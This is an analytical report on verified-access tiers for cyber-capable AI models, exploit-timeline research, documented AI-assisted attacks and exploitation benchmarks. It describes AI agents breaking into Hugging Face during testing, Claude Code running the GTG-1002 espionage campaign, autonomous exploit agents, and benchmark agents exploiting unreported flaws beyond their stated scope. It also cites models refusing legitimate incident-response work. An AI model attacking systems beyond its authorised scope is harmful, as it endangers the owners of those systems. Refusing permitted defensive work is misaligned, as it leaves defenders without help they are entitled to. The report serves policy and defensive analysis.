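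In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release. CyberScoop reports that the first group included roughly 50 organizations, among them Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and that Anthropic added about 150 more in June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a general release needed safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet.

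OpenAI opened its program to more people. In April it planned to extend Trusted Access for Cyber, started earlier in the year, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But the contrast was smaller than it appears from the numbers, because only the highest tier included GPT-5.4-Cyber, the model with the fewest restrictions, and OpenAI offered it first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers.

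Both companies were, to some extent, deciding which organizations would gain an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners, which had access, reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Even so, in October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

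On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older program that had given vetted teams looser limits on its Opus and Sonnet models. The merged program has three tiers and accepts applications (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

### Anthropic's three tiers

Each tier includes recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, but the tiers differ in how far those models will go. The details below come from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

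| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
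| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access has to show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. An in-house red team also has to prove that its employer runs a serious security program, for instance with a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of skill such as certifications or published research.

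Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and list what they can't do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government. A European company that wants this access for testing flight systems therefore depends partly on US officials.

Anthropic also asks for stricter account security at each level, since anyone who stole an approved account would get its looser limits. Defense Access requires multi-factor login, which must be phishing-resistant from December 15. The Red Team tier adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

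Everyone enrolled must let Anthropic retain their data so that Anthropic can look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Without an exemption, the requirement could be awkward for a hospital, whose logs may contain patients' details.

Some things remain off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the ban on denial of service covers reproducing a flaw like CVE-2025-55184, which freezes a server, on one's own test machine.

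### OpenAI's Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's two tiers relax different safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the request screening that runs outside the model, on supported models, while Daybreak Red provides separate models trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured how often its models answered advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, bypassing logins and gaining extra privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answered 95.0%. Blue approval therefore barely helps a user who needs an exploit. The test didn't check whether the answers worked, and it shows little about Blue's value for incident response or malware analysis, which OpenAI recommends it for.

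GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, requires another approval on top of Red. OpenAI first verifies the organization's security setup, and API requests must come from an approved internet address. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find flaws and confirm they can be exploited while staying within the scope researchers set.

OpenAI publishes less about its criteria than Anthropic. According to its help page, applicants may have to describe their organization, its security skills and the work they have in mind, but the page gives no user limit, list of accepted certificates or target time for a decision. Customers who buy a contract can still be refused, and approval does not exempt them from data retention. Individual members have had to use hardware security keys since September 1.

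Individuals also seem to have lost access at OpenAI. In August the company announced that approved individuals and organizations could get Blue and Red. Its help page now limits Red to organizations, with some exceptions that nobody can apply for. OpenAI had promised wider access, but its limit for individuals is now almost the same as Anthropic's.

Neither level of Daybreak removes every safeguard. In May OpenAI said it still blocked verified users from stealing credentials, hiding from defenders, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

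### Giving people the result instead of the model

A company can avoid much of this vetting if customers cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. In a product that only suggests patches, Mythos runs in the background on a fixed task, and the customer cannot ask it for an exploit.

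In rough outline, Claude Security returns each flaw with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch. Customers who want to work on a patch interactively use whatever models they already have. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, offers open-source projects free regular scans by the company's strongest models.

Security companies can also use an approved model in their own services, but Anthropic requires separate permission for each service. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the client only work they have reviewed. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

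OpenAI started a similar partner program in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names NCC Group, SpecterOps and Cisco among the partners. The partners can use Blue or Red in their work for customers, including penetration tests, but can't pass on access to the model.

Limiting outputs works best when a patch or an alert is all the customer needs. It doesn't help much with a disputed flaw, where the maintainer wants to see proof. A list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker, so a scanner must still check that customers own the code they submit. That check is harder with open-source software, because anyone can submit a copy.

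### Three people proving the same flaw

Suppose somebody finds a flaw in a patient portal that many hospitals use, and the flaw may let an outsider run commands on the server. An independent researcher wants to report it under the vendor's bug bounty. A tester on the vendor's own red team wants to know how much damage it could do. A hospital's security team wants to know whether its own server is at risk.

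| Who needs the proof | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bounty hunter | Defense Access: may confirm the flaw, but not develop exploits | Daybreak Blue: may triage the flaw; validating an exploit belongs to Red |
| Vendor's in-house tester | Red Team Access: may develop a working exploit | Daybreak Red: may develop one; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval |
| Hospital's security team | Defense Access: may confirm the flaw on its own portal | Daybreak Blue, or a partner that tests the portal using Red |

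The bounty hunter has the least certain position. Anthropic explicitly allows independent bounty research within a program's rules, but it doesn't say where validating a flaw ends and developing an exploit begins, which matters most for flaws like React2Shell. At OpenAI, the hunter might get more help by waiting until a flaw is public, but by then somebody else would probably have collected the bounty. SiliconANGLE reports that Blue doesn't support finding out whether a newly discovered flaw can be exploited, whereas in OpenAI's May example, a verified user got exploit code for a flaw that was already public.

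The in-house tester can get the most help but has to complete the most paperwork first. If the Red Team application takes longer than two weeks, the vendor can use Defense Access in the meantime, provided it qualifies.

Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access, so the hospital would normally get the same tier as the bounty hunter. Claude Security probably can't help, because the vendor is unlikely to have given the hospital the portal's source code. The hospital could hire one of OpenAI's partners, or a testing firm that has Red Team Access and Anthropic's approval to serve clients. The hospital's staff would then get proof that the portal is vulnerable without having to write or handle an exploit.

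### Researchers who work alone

The rules for individuals fit poorly with bug bounties, in which Google and Apple pay independent researchers for working exploits. These researchers are the most likely to need the Red Team tier without an employer who can apply for it. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, summarizing another outlet's reporting, says the limits now hinder such researchers as well as people who defend networks.

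The practical argument for excluding individuals is that an organization can control devices, run background checks and dismiss someone who misuses a tool, while an individual can only give their name and promise to use the tool responsibly. But the distinction is partly a formality. Anthropic accepts one recent CVE credit in a testing firm's name as evidence for the Red Team tier, so a lone researcher with a registered company might get in, though meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee access. Such a credit shows that the firm found a real flaw, but not that it handles exploits carefully.

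An exploit broker such as Crowdfense has the opposite problem. It is an established organization whose identity is easy to check, so a rule based only on identity would give little reason to refuse it. But it sells exploits to governments, which use them on systems without the owners' consent. Anthropic's permission for internal use covers a customer's own systems, independent bounty research and coordinated disclosure. Selling exploits to such buyers fits none of these, though Anthropic's help page doesn't mention brokers.

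### Refusals after approval

Anthropic warns approved members that its models and classifiers may still block work their tier allows while it reduces false alarms. Claude Code also refused requests in the Android app tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues despite verified access, but those tests predate the new tiers, so the refusal rate may have changed.

OpenAI's permissive models were inconsistent too. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had met persistent refusals and presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as the fix. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said the newer model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional attempts. He added that fewer needless refusals help authorized researchers keep up momentum. SpecterOps is a partner, and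 OpenAI chose which testimony to publish, so his account is weak evidence about the typical user.

Verification is quick for some people. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the security blogger van de Meer (2026) describes a session in September when Opus 5.5 stopped partway through, and van de Meer completed verification the same day. The blogger also explains that blocks can seem arbitrary in part because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never wrote can trigger them.

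Other people won't apply at all, like the engineer who wrote the techtipsy blog post and objected to handing over identity documents. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) treats the post as one person's experience but notes that it collected more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News, which suggests that the complaint resonated. Anthropic's two-day target is shorter than the wait the engineer expected, but still long for a one-line fix.

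### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had a more urgent need in July 2026, when its staff were investigating a break-in by AI agents that OpenAI later traced to its own testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the responders had to submit real attack commands to commercial models for analysis, and that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

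Hugging Face did not name the models. Fortune (2026) mentions one unnamed model from a leading US company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies Claude Opus and Fable. If that is correct, the blocks contradicted the list of benign uses that Anthropic published that month.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. They analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours and estimated that this would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

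Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. This was overstated, since Anthropic and OpenAI both had programs by then, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its own after the incident. But a program is of little use to someone who first hears of it during a break-in. Even a two-day decision would have taken up most of the weekend when the attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems.

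Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, concludes more broadly that each organization should control the safeguards on its own AI. It calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty" and recommends measuring how often models refuse and sending blocked requests to a model the organization runs itself. It doesn't include verified access among its options, even though Cisco is a partner in both companies' programs. Talos may have been writing for organizations with less influence.

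Its advice makes sense for incident response, where an open-weight model only has to be good enough to read logs. The argument is weaker for finding difficult flaws, which a less capable model may miss. If Talos is right that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, verified access will have to become much less troublesome to compete with them.

### Whose system is the target?

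In *The Guardrails Catch The Wrong Hands*, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, points out that fixing code and attacking it can start from the same prompt. Knowing who sent the prompt makes one purpose more likely, but even better vetting can't fully settle the question, because a qualified tester can still attack a system without permission, and a thief can take over the tester's account.

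In OpenAI's demonstration of Red, the prompt is a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's protection for stored secrets and reads data saved by a browser. It doesn't mention whose Mac it is. GPT-5.6-Cyber complies, while the model with Blue access refuses. Without information about the target, the decision to comply has to rest on the account's approval.

The companies accept that verifying a user's identity is not enough. In May OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users target and whether the work is authorized. It expects to admit more people as its checks improve. Anthropic rightly requires that someone approve each red team test in advance, but it relies on the applicant to confirm this. Retained data can help it investigate misuse, but by then the damage may already have happened.

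Training GPT-6 Cyber to stay within a stated scope addresses a different danger, that the model will access systems the researcher never meant to test. This training provides no way to detect that a researcher lied about the scope.

For tests on live websites, a company could require users to prove that they control the target, as firms that issue website certificates already do. Penetration testers would need their clients to complete the check, which is a small burden if the client has agreed to the test. The check would not work for an exploit built on a local copy of the software, because the user can later run the same code against someone else's server without the assistant's help.

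## What real attacks show about the step that holds attackers back

An AI assistant's refusal stops an attack only if the attacker needs the refused step and can't get it any other way. Anthropic and OpenAI let ordinary users find flaws but not exploit them, apparently on the assumption that working exploits are this step. Past attacks can help check this assumption by showing what blocking each step would have prevented. The most careful measurements date from before AI models could do this work. Newer figures come mostly from security companies, which see only what their customers and sensors encounter.

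### What an exploit cost before AI

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, using data from a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. Once the group had an exploitable flaw, it needed a median of 22 days to build a fully working exploit. It finished almost a third of them within a week, but a tenth took more than 90 days.

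An assistant that wrote exploits instantly would therefore have saved BUSBY about three weeks on a typical flaw. That is little time compared with the exploits' average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A refusal might have prevented a less skilled attacker's attack altogether. But the data cover only finished exploits, so they provide no evidence about people who tried and gave up.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile each year. They mention two explanations for this rate, with opposite implications for anyone setting a rule. Flaws may be so hard to find that two people rarely find the same one, in which case a block on finding them would hurt attackers badly. Or there may be so many flaws that different teams keep finding different ones, and an attacker who misses one soon finds another.

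The 5.7% figure doesn't count anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet about it. It is also probably too low for flaws that AI can find today, as Project Zero and Anthropic assumed when they shortened their disclosure deadlines.

### What changed when a flaw became public

Many attackers never needed a zero-day. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers to check whether malicious files exploiting known vulnerabilities had appeared on any computer before those vulnerabilities were public. They identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used as zero-days from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with such attacks.

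Before disclosure, the attacks lasted 312 days on average and mostly hit few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw. The higher figures may be exaggerated, because the method could only find files that Symantec eventually recognized as malicious, and quiet early attacks were the most likely to be missed. Even so, a few attackers evidently found and exploited the flaws themselves, and a much larger number, whom a block on finding flaws would not have stopped, arrived once the flaws were public.

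The same pattern appeared in 2025 with a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server. At least two groups exploited it before a patch existed, and three more did afterward, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

### Whether public exploit code leads to attacks

If latecomers depend on other people's exploits, attacks should be more common where exploit code is public. Such code used to be rare. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) checked 75,807 CVEs from a six-year period against two common collections of public exploits. Only about 4.1% had public exploit code within a year, and for those the median wait was two days. Attackers who hoped for a ready-made exploit therefore usually got one quickly or not at all, so an assistant that writes exploits on request would help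 them most with the flaws that never got one.

The amount of public exploit code has since grown. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs from 2025. It linked much of that year's growth to AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which were misleading or didn't work.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* is the largest comparison of public exploit code with actual attacks, covering almost 60,000 CVEs from 2017 to 2020. Kenna, which sells software for deciding what to patch, commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Cyentia combined patching data from nearly 500 organizations with attack data from several sources, including Fortinet security devices. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the CVEs, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code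 but only 2.6% of the others.

Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organizations. When the code appeared before the patch rather than after it, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier and organizations patched slightly more slowly.

But publication and attack may share a cause. A severe flaw in popular software attracts both researchers who want recognition and criminals who want victims, and each group would work on it without the other. Householder and colleagues found that people were slightly more likely to publish exploits for flaws that were more severe or of a common type. Attacks can also make a flaw newsworthy and so prompt researchers to publish exploit code. And public code helps security firms recognize attacks, so their sensors may count attempts they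 would otherwise miss.

Kenna Security overstates the analysis when it says it ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days. Cyentia tested whether early code led to faster patching or faster detection and found no sign of either. When it looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the gap in attack activity grew from nearly 15 times to nearly 30, so the type of flaw is unlikely to explain the gap. But Cyentia did not compare equally severe flaws in equally popular software, so the software's popularity could still explain it.

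Kenna's figures are also hard to use for setting a stage rule, because they count proofs of concept and working exploits together as exploit code. We can't tell from them which of the two helps attackers more. They do show that any rule about code has limits, since attackers had no known public code for about two-thirds of the flaws they exploited. Either the attackers wrote their own code or the flaw was simple enough to exploit without any.

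### How soon attacks now follow

In 2018, by Google's measure, attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimated that in 2025 they began an average of seven days before the patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The average can fall before the patch even if most attacks come after it, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months pull it down.

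VulnCheck's figures are quite different because the company counts from the publication of the CVE, uses the median, and includes flaws that attackers start exploiting years later. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The table, based on the breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), covers flaws for which the company first saw evidence of exploitation in each period.

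| First exploitation, counted from CVE publication | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited by the day of publication fell back to about its 2024 level, which *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives as 23.6%. The biggest change was in the number first exploited between one and 31 days after publication, which in half a year almost matched the total for all of 2025. This could be because AI is helping attackers turn published flaws into exploits faster or because security firms have become quicker at noticing attacks, and the numbers are small. Garrity, who counts the first month and the day of publication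 together, concludes that early exploitation has held steady.

His figures are more informative about finding flaws. Published CVEs grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Those 14 included only one of the 126 CVEs that Garrity traced to Anthropic's findings. So far, the supply of known flaws has grown much faster than the number exploited, which suggests that a shortage of flaws was not what held most attackers back.

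That conclusion is tentative. These flaws became public because defenders reported them, often with a patch, and nobody can count the ones that attackers found with AI and kept secret. Attackers also often take months or years to start using a flaw, as the table shows.

### How many break-ins begin with a flaw

A rule about exploits can affect only the attacks that use them. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of the breaches in the company's annual study began with an exploited flaw, the first time in 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials. Mandiant found almost the same share, 32%, among the intrusions it investigated in 2025. In the other two-thirds or so, Mandiant often saw attackers talk someone into granting access over the phone or use access that another group had already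 gained.

Verizon's announcement says that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, but its researchers blamed the rise in exploitation more on slow patching, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The patching figures support them. TechTarget reports that the median time to fix a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days, and that organizations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. The median organization also had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. The study covers breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so it offers no evidence about the models of 2026.

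How much a refusal helps depends on how quickly organizations patch. If they need a median of 43 days, keeping an exploit from attackers for an extra two days protects only the few that patch within those two days. Holding it back for a month would protect many more. The benefit also depends on the product. In Kenna's older data, organizations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but needed around 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP software.

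### What AI did in documented attacks

Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organizational failures. Published reports of AI in attacks have since increased. By November 17, 2026, the website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 289 cases, including 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. The site classifies AI as having done some of the attack itself, beyond assisting a person, in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases.

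These numbers depend on what companies notice and choose to publish. The site rates the use of AI as confirmed in 146 cases, usually because an AI company or the investigators had direct evidence. It rates AI use as a credible inference in another 110. Only 57 of the 289 cases had reports from two or more independent publishers.

The most detailed information on which steps attackers give to a model comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, and almost as many had used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. The analysis doesn't give a separate figure for exploits.

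In the second half of the year, attackers, including those with little or moderate skill, used Claude somewhat less to build tools and more to work inside systems they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56%, although better detection may explain part of the increase. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score.

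Anthropic can be surer than most that AI was involved, because it saw the activity on its own service. But the sample includes only accounts that it caught and could describe in detail. How often attackers ask for something also doesn't show how much they need it. They may ask a model to write malware because it is convenient, and may do the work inside a network with ordinary tools they already know. Much of what these accounts asked for, such as malware and ways to hide it, is a prohibited use that Anthropic now tries to block for everyone.

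In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, which it labels GTG-1002, that had broken into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. The attackers connected Claude Code to open-source tools for penetration testers and had it run much of the operation, from scouting and exploitation to stealing data, and choose what to do next. They used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalog of attacker behavior, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out from the other attackers because of how it linked the steps together. Banning the model from writing new exploits might have made little difference here, but nearly everything it did would have fallen under a ban on attacking live systems.

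In May 2026 Google reported a case where AI had helped with an earlier step. A criminal group had a working zero-day exploit that bypassed two-factor login in a popular open-source administration tool. Google had high confidence that AI was involved, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but mistakes in implementing the attack probably interfered. Google says in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery of the plan may also have prevented the attack. Google told the vendor, which released a patch.

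This is the clearest known example of AI helping criminals get past the exploit step for a flaw that nobody had patched. It also shows how much can still go wrong afterward. A model that would find and correct the group's mistakes could have helped it as much as the one that helped write the exploit.

In Google's next case, Russian-speaking hackers used a system that Google's investigators call exploit_agent to exploit n-days, flaws that already had patches. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the system wrote and launched the exploits without a person's involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) adds that such tools are faster but leave conspicuous traces. The hackers' language does not establish whether they worked for a government. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws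 in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state-backed groups and criminals are adopting systems in which several AI agents divide the work.

Some of these systems now appear in more than one investigation. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers research by the security firm TrendAI into one of them, CyberStrikeAI. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that in December Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, where the attackers reached subscriber records and planted hidden access on three servers within 13 minutes.

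| Case | What the AI did | How sure its role is |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Exploited systems and ran much of the attack | Very sure, because Anthropic saw its own model in use |
| Criminal group's zero-day, reported May 2026 | Helped build the exploit | Google has high confidence |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Wrote exploits for patched flaws and launched them | Stated as a finding by Google's investigators |
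| Internet provider, reported December 2026 | Helped run the attack | Microsoft linked the break-in to a known AI attack tool |

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also showed that models can carry out an attack, but no criminal had asked for it, so it is not evidence that a lack of models was holding attackers back.

### How the answer changes with the attacker and the flaw

Different steps hold back different kinds of attackers. Based on these studies and cases, the table lists the most likely obstacle for each kind. The entries for criminal groups rest on the most evidence, and those for novices on the least.

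| Attacker | Zero-day | N-day |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Finding the flaw and building the exploit | Getting a working exploit until someone publishes one, then using it on real targets |
| Criminal group | Getting an exploit and making it reliable | Exploiting the flaw before victims patch, and reaching enough of them |
| State | Little beyond time | Staff to attack many targets at once |

None of the documented cases involves a novice with a zero-day, which would require the novice to both find the flaw and exploit it. With an n-day, someone else has already found the flaw. Refusing to write the exploit matters most in the first days, as with React2Shell before genuine code came out, and for the many flaws that never get public code. Once a good exploit is public, the only help left for an assistant to give is with the attack itself. The low-skilled users in Anthropic's data were already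 getting this kind of help, so blocking work against live systems could have affected them even where blocking exploits would not.

Criminal groups have more ways around a refusal. VulnCheck reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were discovered because attackers were already using them as zero-days, and that roughly a third of the ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Someone in the ransomware trade can evidently build exploits without relying on public ones, though the ransomware group itself may not need to. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 30% of ransomware attacks began with access that someone had gained earlier, twice the share of the previous year. In such cases, an assistant that refuses to build exploits may slow the group that sells the access, but the buyer has no need to ask for an exploit.

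For criminals who do rely on a model, a rule that covers only the first version of an exploit is too narrow. The group that Google caught in May 2026 already had its exploit but failed to get the attack to work. The limit on writing exploits would also have to cover debugging, adapting and hardening them, even though each request may look like ordinary programming on its own.

States lose the least when an assistant refuses to help. BUSBY is the closest available comparison, because groups like it make exploits for government buyers, and its developers needed about three weeks for a typical zero-day without any AI. A public assistant's refusal might set such a team back by about that long on each flaw. GTG-1002 seems to have gained labor from Claude, since one model could do work on many systems that would otherwise have needed a staff of operators. Blocking the assistant from running attacks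 takes that labor away, at least until the attackers move to a model they host themselves.

A limit on writing n-day exploits does the most good early and gradually stops mattering, because these exploits lose value to attackers as organizations patch. A zero-day doesn't lose value this way while it stays secret. The strongest case for restricting help with finding flaws is therefore the one Anthropic made in July 2026 for Fable 5, when it tried to withhold flaws that other models would miss. The exploitation data so far show little sign that attackers are using AI to find many such flaws, but the data would not include any that attackers found and kept to themselves.

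## Testing finding and exploiting as separate skills

A rule that lets an AI model find flaws but not exploit them makes a difference only if the model can exploit them. Developers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that different models attempt under the same conditions. Many benchmarks report only the share of tasks passed, so a company can't tell from the score where its model gets stuck. If a crash counts as a pass, a model that can only crash programs scores as well as one that can take them over. If only a takeover counts, a model that failed at the last step scores the same as one that never reached the faulty code.

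Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that most tests stopped at a proof of concept until spring 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research group, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on many of these older tests, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Two benchmarks that appeared in May 2026 measure what models can do beyond a proof of concept.

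### Starting from a known flaw

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) collects 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, an AI agent receives the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, so it doesn't have to find or reproduce the flaw itself. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieves a secret from the target. A separate AI judge reads the record of each success to check that the agent used the flaw it was given.

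For the main test, the researchers turned off common protections against such attacks. They also used the AI companies' programs for vetted researchers, which removed the classifiers but not the models' own tendency to refuse.

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 on 120, or 13%. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and none of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. With the protections back on, Mythos Preview could still exploit 45 of the 157 flaws it had exploited before, and GPT-5.5 could exploit 21 of its earlier 120.

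The low success rates don't necessarily mean that the models were bad at writing exploits, because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. Between them, the models exploited 239 across all the runs, including some with a six-hour limit. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

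The agents also found flaws nobody had pointed out to them. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of those it got in through a different flaw from the one given. GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 tasks, 90 of them through a different flaw. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it decided the given flaw was a dead end and searched the software for another. A company might want to allow exploits only for flaws that are already public, for instance so that customers can test a patch. These results suggest that a model with that permission could easily end up exploiting a flaw that nobody has reported.

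### Where the models get stuck

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to show how far a model gets when it fails. They divided exploitation into 16 stages in five tiers and tested nine models on 41 known V8 flaws, leaving V8's normal protections on. The agent receives the patch for each flaw and has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. Automatic checks confirm each stage without an AI judge. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each of five models reached a given point in at least one of three attempts.

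| Point reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 16 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Reached memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox in the table is an isolated area of memory meant to keep a flaw in V8 from endangering the rest of the browser. Of the eight models then available to the public, four usually got no further than triggering the flaw. The other four often gained some control inside the sandbox but almost never got out of it. GPT-5.5 used one flaw to run its own code, but only when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Mythos Preview, which wasn't public, ran its own code using 18 flaws.

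Many of the public models' attempts ended with plenty of turns left, so the turn limit wasn't the only thing that stopped them. On the flaws it fully exploited, Mythos Preview could read and change memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and finished between turns 110 and 200. Most of its effort therefore went into work that an ordinary proof of concept doesn't require.

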